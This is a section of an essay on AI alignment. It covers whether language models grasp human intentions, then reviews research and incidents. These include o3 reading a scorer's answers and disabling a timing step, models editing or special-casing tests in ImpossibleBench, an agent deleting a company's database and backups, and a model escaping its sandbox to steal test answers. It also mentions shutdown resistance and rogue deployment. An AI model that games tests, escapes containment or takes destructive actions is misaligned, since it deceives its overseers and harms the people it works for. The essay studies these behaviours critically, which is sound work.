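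Soares objected that the hard part was identifying aims that stay good when something very powerful pursues them, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He thought ordinary people could not identify such aims directly either.

Hibbard's recognizer had the same problem, since a machine that searches enough plans will find the ones its judge overrates. GPT-4's sensible answers are therefore better evidence of how it gives advice than of how it would judge plans found by heavy search. Barnett had expected some people to demand better than human judgement and thought that unreasonable. He pointed out that the wishes essay asks only for the judgements that "you would make".

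One commenter summed up Barnett's side as a very short program, "call GPT and ask it what's good". Another answered that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. A third replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context, while a language model inside the system can follow every step of its reasoning. I think the third commenter was right that these differences make the model much more useful than a stranger, but somebody still has to make the rest of the system act on its answers.

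### Checking both sides against the older texts

Yudkowsky's denial is well supported. In June 2006 he told Hibbard that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley face from a human smile. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, in a passage Barnett himself quotes, warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also "be deliberately constructed to pursue them". The abstract of Soares's paper on value learning makes the same point.

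Barnett's view also has good support. The same agenda calls writing out people's full intentions for a machine "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

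MIRI had expected two separate difficulties, stating a good goal and getting a machine to pursue it, and GPT-4 is evidence mainly about the first.

Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected machines to understand language only shortly before they became dangerous. In 2010 Yudkowsky had quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and added, "Well said." Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them predicted GPT-4's language ability so early, and that it changed some of their views. One reviewer of Barnett's post similarly recalled that people in 2007 generally thought a superintelligence could extract human values, but that this wouldn't help because it would kill everyone.

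GPT-4 weakens Bensinger's 2013 argument about timing, because the model could discuss people's intentions in detail while its makers could still retrain it.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note above the wishes essay. He complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand. He also wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

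He is right about understanding. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so its failure cannot show that understanding is difficult for machines. But the essay does bear on AI, as the note also says, and its readers had good reason to take the genies as stand-ins for AI. In another essay, dated 25 November 2007, Yudkowsky linked to this one while describing people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI".

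A year after his post, Barnett regretted its careless wording and restated the main point. He said language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them rather than pursuing them to a literal extreme. Researchers can test this claim without settling what anyone predicted in 2007.

### A model that said it was breaking the rules

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides some of the clearest evidence that a model can recognize a limit and still break it. METR asked o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, to write a program that would do a certain calculation very fast. The scoring code worked out the correct answer, compared it with the program's answer, and timed the program.

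During scoring, o3's program searched the scoring system's working data for the correct answer and returned that instead of calculating it. It also disabled a step needed for accurate timing, so it appeared almost infinitely fast.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes" after cheating, so it did not always recognize the limit.

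A leading question might have produced o3's later admission, but other evidence supports it. In its code comments, o3 called returning the scorer's answer a "shortcut path". OpenAI also ran a classifier written by METR on o3's private reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. METR read the flagged reasoning and found that it closely matched the cheating o3 described in its visible output.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model can see the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of doing so.

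METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from cheating, adding four different ones to a single task and running the model 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. METR also expected the story to look contrived to the model, which might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

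In these runs the limit was now stated, so knowing better what the user wanted would probably not have helped. This resembles the theorem-proving machine with a low *w*, which predicts people's objections but gives them little weight. However, o3 was not collecting reward as AIXI would, because METR's scores did not feed back into its training. METR's explanation is that o3 had been rewarded for cheating during training and continued to cheat on similar tasks.

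People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, so they also had a reason to cheat. METR knew of only one case in which a person had cheated in the way the models did. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

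METR had to read through runs and decide which counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided most of that work by taking programming tasks from two existing collections and changing the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a program could pass only by breaking the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime.

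Each collection has two versions. One changes the expected answer in a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

Some models edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that counted the test's calls and changed its answer on the second. Another method was to return an object that compares as equal to any value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

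These are the cheating rates for two OpenAI models on the contradictory version:

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks, loose instructions | 92% | Over 85% |
| Small tasks, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Large tasks, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
| Large tasks, strict instructions, with the option to stop and call a human | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the cheating under them may reflect a reasonable guess about which order mattered more. The strictest told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to shape its code around the tests. Stating the limit almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on small tasks, which is the best evidence here that the lack of a stated limit can be the main problem. It helped much less on large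 tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%.

Giving the OpenAI models an acceptable way to give up worked much better. They may have been somewhat inclined to respect the limit, but not enough to do so when the only alternative was to keep failing. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

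Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from using the other tricks. Like BoMAI's sealed room, these measures remove opportunities to cheat without changing what the model would do given the chance.

These figures are rates for impossible tasks, not for everyday work. If 1% of a company's programming tasks had contradictory tests, and a model cheated on 54% of those, it would cheat on about 0.5% of all its tasks. Even on the impossible tasks, models often did not cheat. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the small tasks with a single altered test, and the average for all the models on the large contradictory tasks was 38%. But these rates count only successful cheating, so models must have attempted it more often.

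More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues also had language models check records of the runs for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the small tasks but 42% to 65% on the large ones.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

By 2026 people were connecting models to real accounts and letting them act for long periods without supervision. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes three cases from that year. In April, an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all its backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test in an isolated environment broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. In a case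 reported in August, an agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

Raghavan and Schneier treat all three as cases of an agent completing its task against its controllers' intentions, but the causes may differ. The gym agent broke an implicit constraint that almost any current model could state if asked. The OpenAI model left an enclosure that its developers had built to contain it, so the limit was fairly explicit. The agent that deleted the database may not have foreseen that this would delete the backups too, in which case it needed to understand the consequences of its actions better.

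They argue that AI still lacks the human skill of grasping the unstated context that makes a request sensible. Given o3's answers to METR, this is too strong as a general claim about knowledge, but it is more plausible as a claim about whether agents reliably use that context when they act. They have proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant. This would be useful because we cannot estimate from three incidents how often agents break implicit constraints in ordinary use, and their essay gives no rates.

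### Whether cheating leads to worse

Cheating on a programming test does little harm in itself, and METR called the behaviour it saw relatively benign. The code usually failed in obvious ways, and the models openly described what they were doing. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that, under some conditions, models rewarded for cheating during training also deceived people, sabotaged work, or pretended to share their trainers' aims. This does not mean that every model that cheats will do these things, but it is a reason to take minor cheating seriously.

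METR warned that penalizing cheating whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cited early evidence that strong training pressure can have that effect. A later fall in detected cheating could then mean that models had become either more honest or harder to catch. Yudkowsky had described the same difficulty to Goertzel in 2003 as a silent catastrophic failure. METR preferred to fix the faulty scoring code so that the trick no longer raises the score.

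Evidence on resource-seeking and resistance to shutdown is harder to interpret. Models have interfered with attempts to switch them off in some staged tests and complied in others. Testers often give the model an unfinished task and few honest ways to finish it, so resistance may reflect conflicting instructions rather than a wish to survive. The model may also recognize that it is being tested, or continue the story as a fictional character would. These tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

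METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew on wider access, including to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents working inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. This conclusion does not mean that any agents did so.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

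In the story usually credited to Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's language model.

Claude worked on the problem repeatedly for months under expert guidance, according to a description from *Quanta Magazine* cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By contrast, most of the mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said he had set out to combine two ideas and had guided the work to the right setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the main steps runs from 6 October to 16 November.

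An earlier attempt was closer to the bare request in the story. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude, asked to try the Riemann hypothesis, failed to prove it but found a related result. Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request, but the result was not an unintended means, because nobody would have forbidden it.

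Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after confirming four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

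These checks also rule out the main ways of cheating on this kind of task, such as proving a slightly different theorem or exploiting a bug in one checker. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Yudkowsky warned in response that the methods should generalize to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. A proof is unusually easy to test, but nobody can write a complete test for implicit constraints that nobody has listed. Even for this proof, the checks did not explain why the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians want to understand. Alpöge's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide, at 265 pages, still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Alpöge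 says he intends to write the argument up properly.

The story concerns a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and which can seize whatever it needs and is more likely to succeed if it does. Claude produced its proof under human direction and without seizing anything. This refutes the idea that any machine able to prove the hypothesis would destroy the world in the process, but the story does not depend on that idea. Even with *w* at 0, the theorem-proving machine would stay on its own computer if seizing others was impossible or would not improve its chances.

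Claude's good behaviour on this project is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with more power and less supervision. A model that gave people's objections no weight would probably have behaved just as well under these conditions, like the selfish AI that Yudkowsky described to Goertzel.
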